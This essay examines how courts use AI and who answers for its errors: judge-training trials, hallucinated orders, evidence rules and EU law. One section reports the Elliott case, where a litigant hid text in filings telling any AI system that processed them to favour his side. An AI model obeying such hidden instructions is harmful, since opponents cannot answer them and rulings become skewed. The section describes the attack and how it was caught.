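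Compared with the general course, targeted training moved judges towards improving text and summarising, and away from open-ended legal questions. The course had warned that models are especially likely to invent things when answering these. Improving text is safer because the judge knows what she meant. If a model rewrites her paragraph on a tenant's notice period and changes 30 days to 60, she can catch the mistake by comparing the versions, but if she asks it how long the notice period is, she has to find the law herself to check the answer.

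Summaries are harder to check than Mehmood and colleagues suggest by grouping them with text improvement. A judge can tell whether a summary is clear, but she has to read the file to find out whether the summary omits an important document, and the summary was supposed to save her that work.

The trial's main results don't show how often judges checked the answers. The course taught them to check, and Pakistan's Supreme Court had told judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references. Counting how often judges opened the footnotes would have been a useful start.

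### Why appeal rates are a weak measure of correctness

Instead, Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs that the extra decisions were worse. Appeals didn't rise in districts with more trained judges, which matters more than the slight fall they found. That fall was about 0.15 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases for every 20 percentage points of exposure, compared with an average of about 19 per 1,000. They call it suggestive because it isn't statistically significant after the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes at once.

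That is only weak evidence that the decisions were right. More than 98% of resolved cases never led to an appeal, and a mistake can affect the figures only if a litigant notices it and has the money and patience to contest it. Fluent writing could also discourage appeals by making wrong decisions look right.

Suppose that 10% of decisions are wrong, and that losing parties appeal 5% of the wrong decisions and 1.5% of the correct ones. There would be 18.5 appeals per 1,000 cases. Now suppose an AI tool raises the share of wrong decisions to 15%, but its polished reasons persuade more losing parties not to appeal, so they appeal only 3.5% of the wrong decisions and still 1.5% of the correct ones. Appeals would fall to 18 per 1,000 cases, even though the number of wrong decisions had risen by half.

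Reversals would be more informative, because a second court would have looked at the case. But they may take years to appear in Pakistan, and they wouldn't cover cases that nobody appealed.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the programme. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42% for the control group, though the evidence for this difference is statistically weak. Two Pakistani lawyers who did not know which opinion was which agreed with the model's ratings about 71% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other, so the measure captures something that lawyers value in a written opinion. But a well-written opinion can still rest on a misreading of the evidence, and readers need the case file to find that out.

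### A lawyer who read out AI answers in court

A lawyer who uses an AI system to answer a judge's questions during a hearing has little time to check what it writes. In November 2026 Tom Applewhite, a lawyer for a man suing United States Steel over his treatment as an employee, appeared before Judge Nancy Rosenstengel in federal court in Illinois. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge*, she noticed that he typed on his phone after almost every question and then read the answer from the screen. He told her that he had spent time preparing the system, including the night before, and that it was a closed system that drew on ten years of case records.

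She told him to argue the case himself, but he seemed to carry on as before. In a 30 November order, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom*, she wrote that there was "no sign that he paused to assess" whether the answers were accurate or helped his client. She barred lawyers, and people representing themselves, from using AI to present arguments in her court or during trials.

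Rosenstengel didn't sanction Applewhite, and she found no invented quotations or citations in his written filings. His client lost for reasons she said had nothing to do with AI. The answers he read out may have been good, but she objected that he had no way of knowing whether they were, since a lawyer who reads out an answer seconds after it appears can't have compared it with the record. Preparing the system the night before might make its answers more reliable on average, but it doesn't check any particular answer.

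Applewhite told Reuters that such tools could help employees take on companies with far greater resources. That is a serious argument for using AI to prepare a case, but a weaker one for using it at a hearing, where the judge asks questions partly to find out what the lawyer can defend.

Unchecked reliance on AI is much harder to spot in writing than when a judge can see the phone, as Rosenstengel could, though the output sometimes gives it away. In *White v. Walmart*, an employment case in Indiana, the plaintiff's lawyer fed Walmart's answers to his requests for information straight into an AI program. It found fault with all of them, so its output didn't show which objections were worth making. The National Law Review's *Indiana Federal Court Finds You Cannot Rely on AI As a Replacement* reports that the judge quickly recognised the complaints as AI-generated and called relying on AI this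 way "a perilous shortcut".

Officials take similar shortcuts. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) describes a New York federal decision about a government that used ChatGPT to sort grants by whether they involved diversity, equity and inclusion. Judges also have to worry about their own staff. Matthewman (2026), a judge, writes that it would be "a very bad day indeed" for a judge to discover AI hallucinations in an order she had already entered.

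### Review can fail without AI

Careless review existed before language models. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles Superior Court had granted default judgment, meaning the creditor won because the defendant never responded. Nobody argues the defendant's side in such cases, so the defendant depends on the court to check the creditor's paperwork.

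In 4% of the cases, the court should not have entered judgment at all because of defects. In 10%, it should have awarded less because of inconsistencies, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. If courts miss this many problems, a promise of human review gives defendants little protection.

Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that uses language models to check each file against a fixed list of legal requirements. It makes a recommendation on each requirement and cites supporting documents, and an expert user then decides. On requirements that involved a lot of searching, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. These are the best results, not averages, but they show that AI can make review faster and more accurate.

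The citations probably matter a great deal. If the assistant cites a contract to support the amount claimed, the reviewer can open the contract and check. Checking is harder when the assistant reports that a document is missing, because no citation can show that something isn't in the file.

### How a court could show that its review is real

A court could test its reviewers by planting errors in some AI drafts from closed cases, for example by reversing a precedent's holding, changing a date, or leaving out an affidavit that should decide the case. Reviewers would know that some drafts contained planted errors, but not which ones. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

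The test also needs unaltered drafts, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, and it needs a reasonable number of errors. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50, the court could be fairly confident that they catch between 79% and 96% of errors of that kind. People read more carefully when they know they're being tested, so the court should spread the altered drafts over months of ordinary work. If it used live cases, someone would have to remove each planted error before the ruling went out.

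Courts should also record when judges override a draft, but a count of overrides doesn't show whether judges are catching errors. Suppose two judges each review 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and each rejects 50. One rejects 45 of the wrong drafts and 5 correct ones, while the other rejects drafts at random and catches only two or three of the wrong ones. To tell the two judges apart, the court would need experienced lawyers to examine a sample of the drafts that each accepted and rejected.

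Recording a judge's view before she sees the draft would also help. The three judges Wu interviewed said they make up their minds before AI writes anything. Short, time-stamped notes would let a court confirm this and see how often a draft changed a judge's mind.

The court could then withhold the draft in a random tenth of cases. If judges reached the draft's result 80% of the time without seeing it and 95% of the time after seeing it, the drafts would be changing the outcome in about 15 of every 100 cases. This influence could be good or bad, depending on whether the drafts were right, but the court would know how large it was.

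Judges may object that these records would expose their private deliberations. A court could largely address this by keeping individual notes confidential and publishing only totals, including how many planted errors its reviewers missed.

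## Who answers when a decision that rests on AI is wrong

A litigant who loses a case she should have won usually starts by reading the written reasons to find out why she lost and where the mistake is. She then appeals, and the appeal court checks the reasons against the law and the record. If the judge behaved badly, she can also complain to the body that disciplines judges. All of this works best when the reasons record why the judge reached the decision, which they may not do if an AI system supplied them.

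### The order that Judge Wingate withdrew

In June 2025 teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged Mississippi's House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing parts of the law.

Much of the order was made up, as the appeal court's later findings show (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. It claimed without evidence that three universities or colleges had already cancelled DEI programmes. It attributed to the statute four phrases that the statute doesn't contain, including "critical race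 theory". It cited declarations from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist".

*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University among the false plaintiffs. A reader who knew roughly what the lawsuit was about would have expected groups like these.

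The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate then removed the order from the public docket and filed a corrected version on 23 July, but dated it 20 July. According to News From The States, the state asked him to restore the original so an appeal court would have a complete record. He refused on 1 August. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties* reports that he attributed the problems to "clerical errors" and wouldn't say more. Later that month he issued a preliminary injunction, which is meant to last until the case is decided, and incorporated the corrected order into it by reference.

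Wingate explained the error only after Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order blocking* (2025) quotes at length his reply, which he sent through the office that administers the federal courts. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket, and that an early draft had gone out without the usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight" and said that a second clerk would now review every draft and his staff would attach a printed copy of each cited case.

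This explains how an unreviewed draft became public, but not why the corrected version still cited a nonexistent 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation in July 2025, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) passed this on to its readers, many of them lawyers, the same month. The citation stayed in the order, and so in the injunction, until it came up at the appeal hearing 13 months later.

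On the day Wingate withdrew his order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained invented quotations, as ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) attributes the errors in both rulings to AI use by an intern in one judge's chambers and a law clerk in the other's. Neals, too, said the decision had not gone through his normal review.

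### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated Wingate's injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and ordered that another judge take over the case. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion calls the earlier proceedings "a botch job". It gives the new judge detailed instructions on how to read the law but doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

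One other judge joined Smith's opinion in full. The third, Catharina Haynes, joined only the last paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case. The harsh criticism of Wingate therefore comes from two judges, though all three agreed to replace him.

Apart from the invented material, Smith thought that Wingate had misread U.S. Supreme Court precedent and had accepted the plaintiffs' claims with "barely a glance" at the state's arguments. The injunction would probably have failed on those grounds even if nobody had used AI.

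AI mattered more to the decision to change judges. The court had to consider, among other things, whether Wingate would have substantial difficulty putting aside findings that had turned out to be wrong. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), a polemic against legal AI, reproduces this part of the opinion. Smith noted that Wingate had cut the false facts from his order without explaining why the order should stand without them. He also thought a judge in this position would naturally be tempted to prove he had been right all along.

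Much of the burden fell on the plaintiffs, who hadn't written the order or opposed the state's request to correct it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026), the blocked parts of the law would take effect soon after the deadline to seek a rehearing passed, or after the court refused one. The plaintiffs had to start again with a new judge 14 months after winning their injunction.

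### Reviewing reasons that nobody held

According to the opinion, Wingate claimed that the invented material didn't affect his reasoning. If it did, he should have reconsidered the order when he deleted the material. If it didn't, the original order gave the parties reasons that weren't his. Either way, the parties couldn't learn from the order why he had ruled that way.

Legaltech Monitor (2026) reports that Smith asked at the hearing whether the court could be confident that the false names and statements "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning". An appeal court has no good way to find out. In his written opinion, Smith accuses the trial court of manipulating the law, and adds "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent". This is more a jibe than a finding, since Wingate had admitted only that a clerk used AI on a draft of the first order. But it matters whether the judge or the software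 made the mistake. A judge who misread a precedent can learn from the correction and apply it properly next time. If software misread the precedent and the judge only skimmed the draft, the appeal court is correcting a view that nobody held.

The same court had already faced this uncertainty in February 2026, when it reviewed a ruling by Xavier Rodriguez in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who says he makes up his mind before AI drafts anything, had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI for some of his work on a Texas election-law case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial* (2026) quotes the appeal court as "uncertain" whether he meant this case. If three appeal judges with the whole court record can't tell whether AI contributed to a ruling, the losing party is unlikely to be able to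 either.

On questions of law, appeal courts mostly review the ruling and not the judge's mind. They decide these questions afresh, so they can correct an error whoever made it.

Findings of fact are different because appeal courts largely defer to the trial judge on them. Suppose a system reads the transcript and drafts a finding that a tenant lied, and the judge adopts it without much thought. The appeal court will defer to that finding as if it came from someone who had watched the tenant testify. AI findings would then receive this protection even though no legislature or court has decided that they deserve it.

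### How blame moves between judge, clerk and supplier

When an AI-assisted ruling is wrong, everyone involved can blame someone else. Wingate said he had taken "appropriate action" about the law clerk's conduct. A clerk in this position could answer that she was writing an early draft for other people to check. The supplier could say that it warns users to verify the output, as AI companies generally do. Each excuse is partly fair, so it is hard to say who should answer for the order.

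The other side's lawyer can also be part of the chain. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* mentions a Georgia divorce ruling, *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), that an appeal court overturned because the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, so the wife was bound by her opponent's reasoning, which the appeal court suspected came from a chatbot.

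Lawyers are easier to punish than judges. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for using AI to write much of a brief without checking it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026). Eight months later the court imposed no sanction on Judge Wingate. Appeal courts usually remedy a bad ruling by reversing it, and complaints about a judge's conduct go through a separate process, so the contrast may be less unfair than it looks. The judge's mistake is still worse because, as Louisiana appeal judge Scott Schlegel told ABA Journal, "When judges do it, it becomes the law."

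AI suppliers have mostly avoided liability. A lawyer who faced a disciplinary referral over AI errors in a brief sued court officials and OpenAI. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that the judge held the officials immune and declined to take up the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI, so the ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

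### A lawsuit against the judge

T. Matthew Phillips tried to sue Mari Parlade, a state judge in Nevada, claiming that Parlade had decided his case by relying wholly on AI, "without any discretionary human thought". American judges have absolute immunity from damages claims over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips argued that a judge who hands the whole decision to a machine hasn't performed a judicial act.

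On 12 August 2026 a federal court dismissed the suit in *Phillips v. Parlade*. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts ask whether it is a normal function of a judge, whether it happened in chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in her official role. Issuing a ruling in a pending case easily qualifies. None of these questions concerns how much thought went into the act, so immunity applied even if everything Phillips alleged was true.

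Judges are normally immune from lawsuits over their judicial decisions. In the leading case, *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without a hearing or anyone to represent the girl. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the daughter couldn't sue him. The justification is that judges who feared a lawsuit from every losing party would decide timidly, and that litigants have other remedies.

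Phillips had other remedies, because immunity bars a claim for damages but not an appeal or a complaint to the state's judicial discipline commission. The court also didn't say that judges may delegate their decisions to AI. But if immunity is tolerable because people can appeal, it matters a good deal whether the appeal court can see how the judge reached her decision.

Phillips's evidence was also weak. According to FindLaw, local rules required his motions to include the phrase "memorandum of points and authorities". His motions had the phrase, but not in capital letters, and he took the judge's failure to notice the phrase as proof that only software had read them. A tired clerk could easily have missed it too. Berman points out that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. When courts keep no record of AI use, a litigant has to guess from clues like this, and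 a judge who did all the work herself can't easily prove it.

### Text that only the software can read

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case, a man representing himself hid text in his court filings that software could read but people couldn't see. The text instructed any AI system that might process the documents to take his side. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the court took away his right to file electronically. CyberPeace's *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* says the ruling of 6 August 2026 may be the first in the United States to punish a party for hiding such instructions in a pleading.

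A fair hearing requires each side to know what the other has told the judge, so that it can reply. That is why a party may not send the judge a private note. Text hidden in a filing for the court's AI system to read is like a private note to the judge's software. If it made the system's summary slightly too favourable to one side, the summary would still look normal. The opponent couldn't see the hidden argument to answer it, the judge wouldn't know that anyone had made it, and it wouldn't appear in the ruling.

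This did not happen to the defendant here. Zeller says in *AI Advisory* that no AI read the filings and that a court employee noticed an odd stretch of blank space. The case therefore shows that someone tried this, but does not show whether it works. Courts can also easily reduce the risk by giving their software only the text that appears on the printed page.

A party could still write visible text to suit the software a court is known to use. Lawyers have always written for particular judges, but their opponents can read what they write and usually know the judge's tastes equally well. Opponents may know much less about what affects the software's output.

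### Horizon and Robodebt

People trusted computers too much in court long before language models existed. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. It sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was, and the Post Office treated the sub-postmasters who ran those branches as thieves. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison while pregnant after a jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including hers, in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others in 2024.

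A rule of evidence made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed this requirement, courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence that they didn't. That presumption may be reasonable for a pocket calculator, but it was hard for a sub-postmaster to rebut because she had only her own screen and receipts, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults.

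Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and the Post Office resisted handing it over when several hundred sub-postmasters sued. In 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

In Australia, a welfare scheme known as Robodebt compared what people had told the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. Unless she produced old payslips, the system could treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work, and demand some of her benefits back.

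The government used this method to claim more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It conceded in 2019 that such debts were unlawful. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had raised doubts before the scheme began.

Some people did win their appeals. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard them, ruled several times that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal against his decisions. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't find them. The government kept using the method because each successful challenge corrected only the debt in question.

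### What fluent reasons add to the danger

Neither Horizon nor Robodebt appeared to understand anything. Horizon displayed shortfalls and Robodebt issued debt notices. Both harmed the people accused, but those people at least knew that nobody had explained the figures. A language model could have written each sub-postmaster a plausible explanation for the missing money, such as a busy week, a new assistant or a run of late deposits. The sub-postmaster would then have had to disprove the explanation as well as the number, and a jury might have found the explanation easier to believe.

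Giving each person a separate explanation could also hide a common cause. The sub-postmasters' campaign grew because people who thought they were alone discovered that others had almost the same experience. With Robodebt, lawyers could see that thousands of debts rested on the same faulty calculation. If a model had given each person a different explanation tailored to their file, the cases would have looked unrelated even if the same fault had caused them all.

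English law presumed that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, worked correctly. No similar presumption applies to a language model's reasoning, but automation bias may have much the same effect, because a judge who reads a competent AI draft starts from it and looks for reasons to change it.

But reasons also help people find mistakes. The lawyers in Mississippi found Wingate's errors within two days, while the sub-postmasters needed about twenty years to prove in court that Horizon was faulty. Wingate's order contained specific claims about parties, witnesses and the wording of a statute, which anyone with the court file could check. A bare order to stop enforcing the law would have contained no such claims to check.

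But errors like those in Mississippi are unusually easy to catch. Better systems and routine citation checks should make invented people and cases rarer. The remaining mistakes will be more like giving too little weight to a real witness, which nobody can find by searching a docket. Even in Mississippi, the one false citation that looked like all the others went uncorrected for more than a year.

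### The case that AI makes courts more accountable

Defenders of AI in courts can raise many of the same objections to human judges. Nobody can replay a judge's thoughts or her private conversations with her clerk, but an AI system's work can leave a complete record. If the Mississippi clerk's exchange with Perplexity were available, it would probably show what the clerk asked for and whether the tool invented the four witnesses. The researchers who gave JudgeGPT to Pakistani judges could read the prompts and see which ones asked it to do the judging, while no similar record exists of what judges ask human clerks to do.

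A system can also be run again on the same file. Suppose it picks its words partly by chance, and so finds for the landlord 70% of the time and the tenant 30%. A single rerun would match the original result only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the tenant would learn little from it. A hundred runs would estimate the landlord's share to within about nine percentage points. The tenant would then know that she had lost a close case partly by luck. A human judge's ruling might have gone the other way just as easily, but the tenant could never measure that.

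This is a strong argument, but it describes what courts could do rather than what they do now. In Mississippi the public learned about the AI use only because of a senator's letter. The appeal court could read the original order because the state's lawyers had put their own copy on file, and Arrington quotes Smith calling his court "lucky" that they had. To make the defenders' claim true, a court would have to keep at least these records:

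| Record | What it would let someone find out |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version, its settings and any standing instructions | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
| Each document as the software received it | Whether a page was missing or contained hidden text |
| Every prompt and answer, including discarded ones | Whether someone kept asking until the answer suited them |
| Every draft, showing who changed what and when | Which reasons came from a person |
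| Every order the court replaced | What the court originally told the parties |

A clerk who uses a personal account leaves none of this with the court, so the court would have to provide an approved tool and forbid others. Suppliers also retire old models, so a court that wants to rerun a decision two years later needs either a contract that keeps the old version available until the time for appeals has passed or a model it can store and run itself.

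The Horizon error log existed all along, but the sub-postmasters didn't have it, so keeping records isn't enough. The parties should at least learn that AI was used, for which task and on which documents, because otherwise they won't know what to ask for. The prompts and drafts are more sensitive, since they may reveal a judge's tentative thoughts. A court could keep them sealed and let the appeal court open them when a party points to a specific problem, such as a witness who doesn't exist, which would have been enough in the Mississippi case.

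The records could show that a judge received a 30-page draft at 4.10 and signed it at 4.14. They wouldn't show whether she agreed with the reasons in it, but a disciplinary body could ask her what she did in those four minutes.

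## What legal rules say about decisions that rest on AI

A judge who signs a draft four minutes after receiving it has issued a ruling, but it is less clear whether she has made a decision. Courts faced this question before language models existed, because tax offices and banks had already automated their paperwork.

### Whether anyone made a decision

In November 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a program that filled in template letters. The resulting letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January, and that this "payout figure" included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

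The tax office later told Pintarich that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed nearly all the interest. The officer had never read the letter and had meant only to give him time to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the tax office by two judges to one. The majority agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so the letter didn't express a decision. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

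Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought that if the officer had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing that the wording had changed, it would still have been a decision. He also thought the majority's test was becoming outdated, since government departments already relied on software to decide cases in bulk.

A judge who reads an AI draft, checks it against the file and agrees with it has gone through a mental process, even though she didn't write the words. If she signs the draft without reading it, the majority's test in *Pintarich* suggests that she may not have decided anything. But a losing party would struggle to use the case against her. It concerned a tax official's power, whereas a court's order normally binds the parties until a court sets it aside. The tax officer also admitted that he hadn't read the letter, and few judges would make a similar admission.

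The majority's test can also protect the wrong side. The tax office did not have to keep a promise that a man had relied on when he borrowed money, because its officer hadn't thought about the interest.

The European Union's Court of Justice took almost the opposite approach in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

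EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. It held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had no way to demand an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

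*The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) calls this an expansive reading. Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, adds that Britain has since loosened its own version of the law. The general prohibition now covers only especially sensitive data, such as medical records. For other data, organisations may automate decisions if they inform the people affected, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

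Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, if the judges in one court almost always adopted a system's recommendations, those recommendations might count as the decisions, even though a judge signed each one. Litigants could then demand an explanation of how the system produced them. It is uncertain whether the Court of Justice would go that far, because *SCHUFA* was about private lending, and EU law lets governments authorise automated decisions with safeguards.

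*Pintarich* is close to the position that refuses deference, because a correct letter would have had no more legal force than a mistaken one if nobody had thought about it. *SCHUFA* doesn't forbid deference, but when people defer heavily to a score, it treats the score as the decision and gives the person affected rights against whoever produced the score.

### How much weight the output may carry

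Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors linked the car to a drive-by shooting, but Loomis denied taking part. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate because the program's maker treated the calculation as a trade secret.

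In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use such scores. A judge may consider them, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report must also include a warning about the program's limits, including studies that raised concerns that it may wrongly rate minority offenders as high-risk more often than others.

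On paper, this treats AI output as evidence to weigh, but in practice it is hard to give something weight and also stop it from determining the result. Suppose a judge would keep an offender in the community if she thought his risk of reoffending was below 40%. The rest of the file suggests 35%, and an AI risk score raises her estimate to 45%. If she sends him to prison, the score has made the difference, even though it wasn't her only reason. Forbidding this would leave the score with no real weight, so a rule that lets judges weigh the score can only bar them from making it the sole reason.

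The Wisconsin justices relied partly on the trial judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. A judge can say this sincerely and be wrong, because he never had to choose a sentence without having seen the scores.

The English Court of Appeal was less tolerant of secret software in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case Sales describes. It held that a police force using facial recognition should have satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable racial bias. The judges understood why the manufacturer wanted to keep its data confidential but didn't accept this as an excuse. The ruling rests on British public authorities' duty to consider equality, so it doesn't govern how a judge reasons. But testing software before using it protects people better than printing a warning on each report.

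Sentencing hearings in the United States are mostly exempt from the ordinary rules of evidence. At a trial, an expert who relies on an AI system has to show that it is reliable. But Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a summary in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a non-expert witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

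Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 was meant to close this gap. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. That party would have to show that the output would help the judge or jury, rested on sufficient facts or data, and came from reliable methods that suited the case.

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Jesse Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, sets out a revised draft rule. It would require notice to the other side and, normally, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability.

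The committee's explanatory note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually exclude the result. But an expert could overcome this by explaining how the developers trained the system and showing, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low. The court would ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether someone could reproduce the output. Rule 707 would therefore let a party rely on a system's track record when nobody can explain its result, as courts do with breathalysers. A well-written answer from the system wouldn't help the party meet any of these requirements.

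The proposal has stalled. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025 but decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was by then more than three years from taking effect. The committee consulted outside experts in October, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that they struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software. The revised draft covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, which might include a satnav's estimated arrival time. In November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

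Bellin's solution, according to his article's title, is the hearsay rule, which generally keeps out statements that people made outside the courtroom. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the inability to cross-examine an AI process sounds more like a reason to exclude its output. A stronger objection to Bellin's solution is that the federal rule defines a statement as something a person says, writes or does, so applying it to a chatbot would require an amendment or a broad reading of the rule.

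Ontario may act sooner. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. Judges would then assess the system's reliability. A party that used a commercial chatbot could easily disclose the prompts but may know almost nothing about how the developer trained it.

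These proposals all treat AI output as evidence only when a party offers it. They would not have applied when Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT about "landscaping", because he was doing his own research. For that kind of question, American judges have little guidance beyond the *Skidmore* factors, such as how thorough and well reasoned the answer is.

### Who has to make the decision

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Systems that do similar work in arbitration or mediation are also high-risk. Recital 61 says that AI may support judges, but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". This is the clearest statement in EU law that courts should not defer to AI, and it makes no exception for accurate systems. But a recital explains a law's purpose and doesn't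 create a duty by itself.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the binding rule on oversight, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions about them. A judge using a system that complies with Article 14 could reject any draft it produces, but compliance doesn't ensure that she reads drafts carefully enough to know which to reject.

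The Act also has an exception for systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only improve work a person has already finished. Software that polishes a judge's completed ruling would probably qualify. The exception covers some preparatory tasks too. A case summary wouldn't qualify if the judge relied on it to learn what the dispute was about, although a supplier might argue that summaries are preparatory.

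The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for AI systems used in courts from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the duties will suit products made for courts better than general chatbots, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose.

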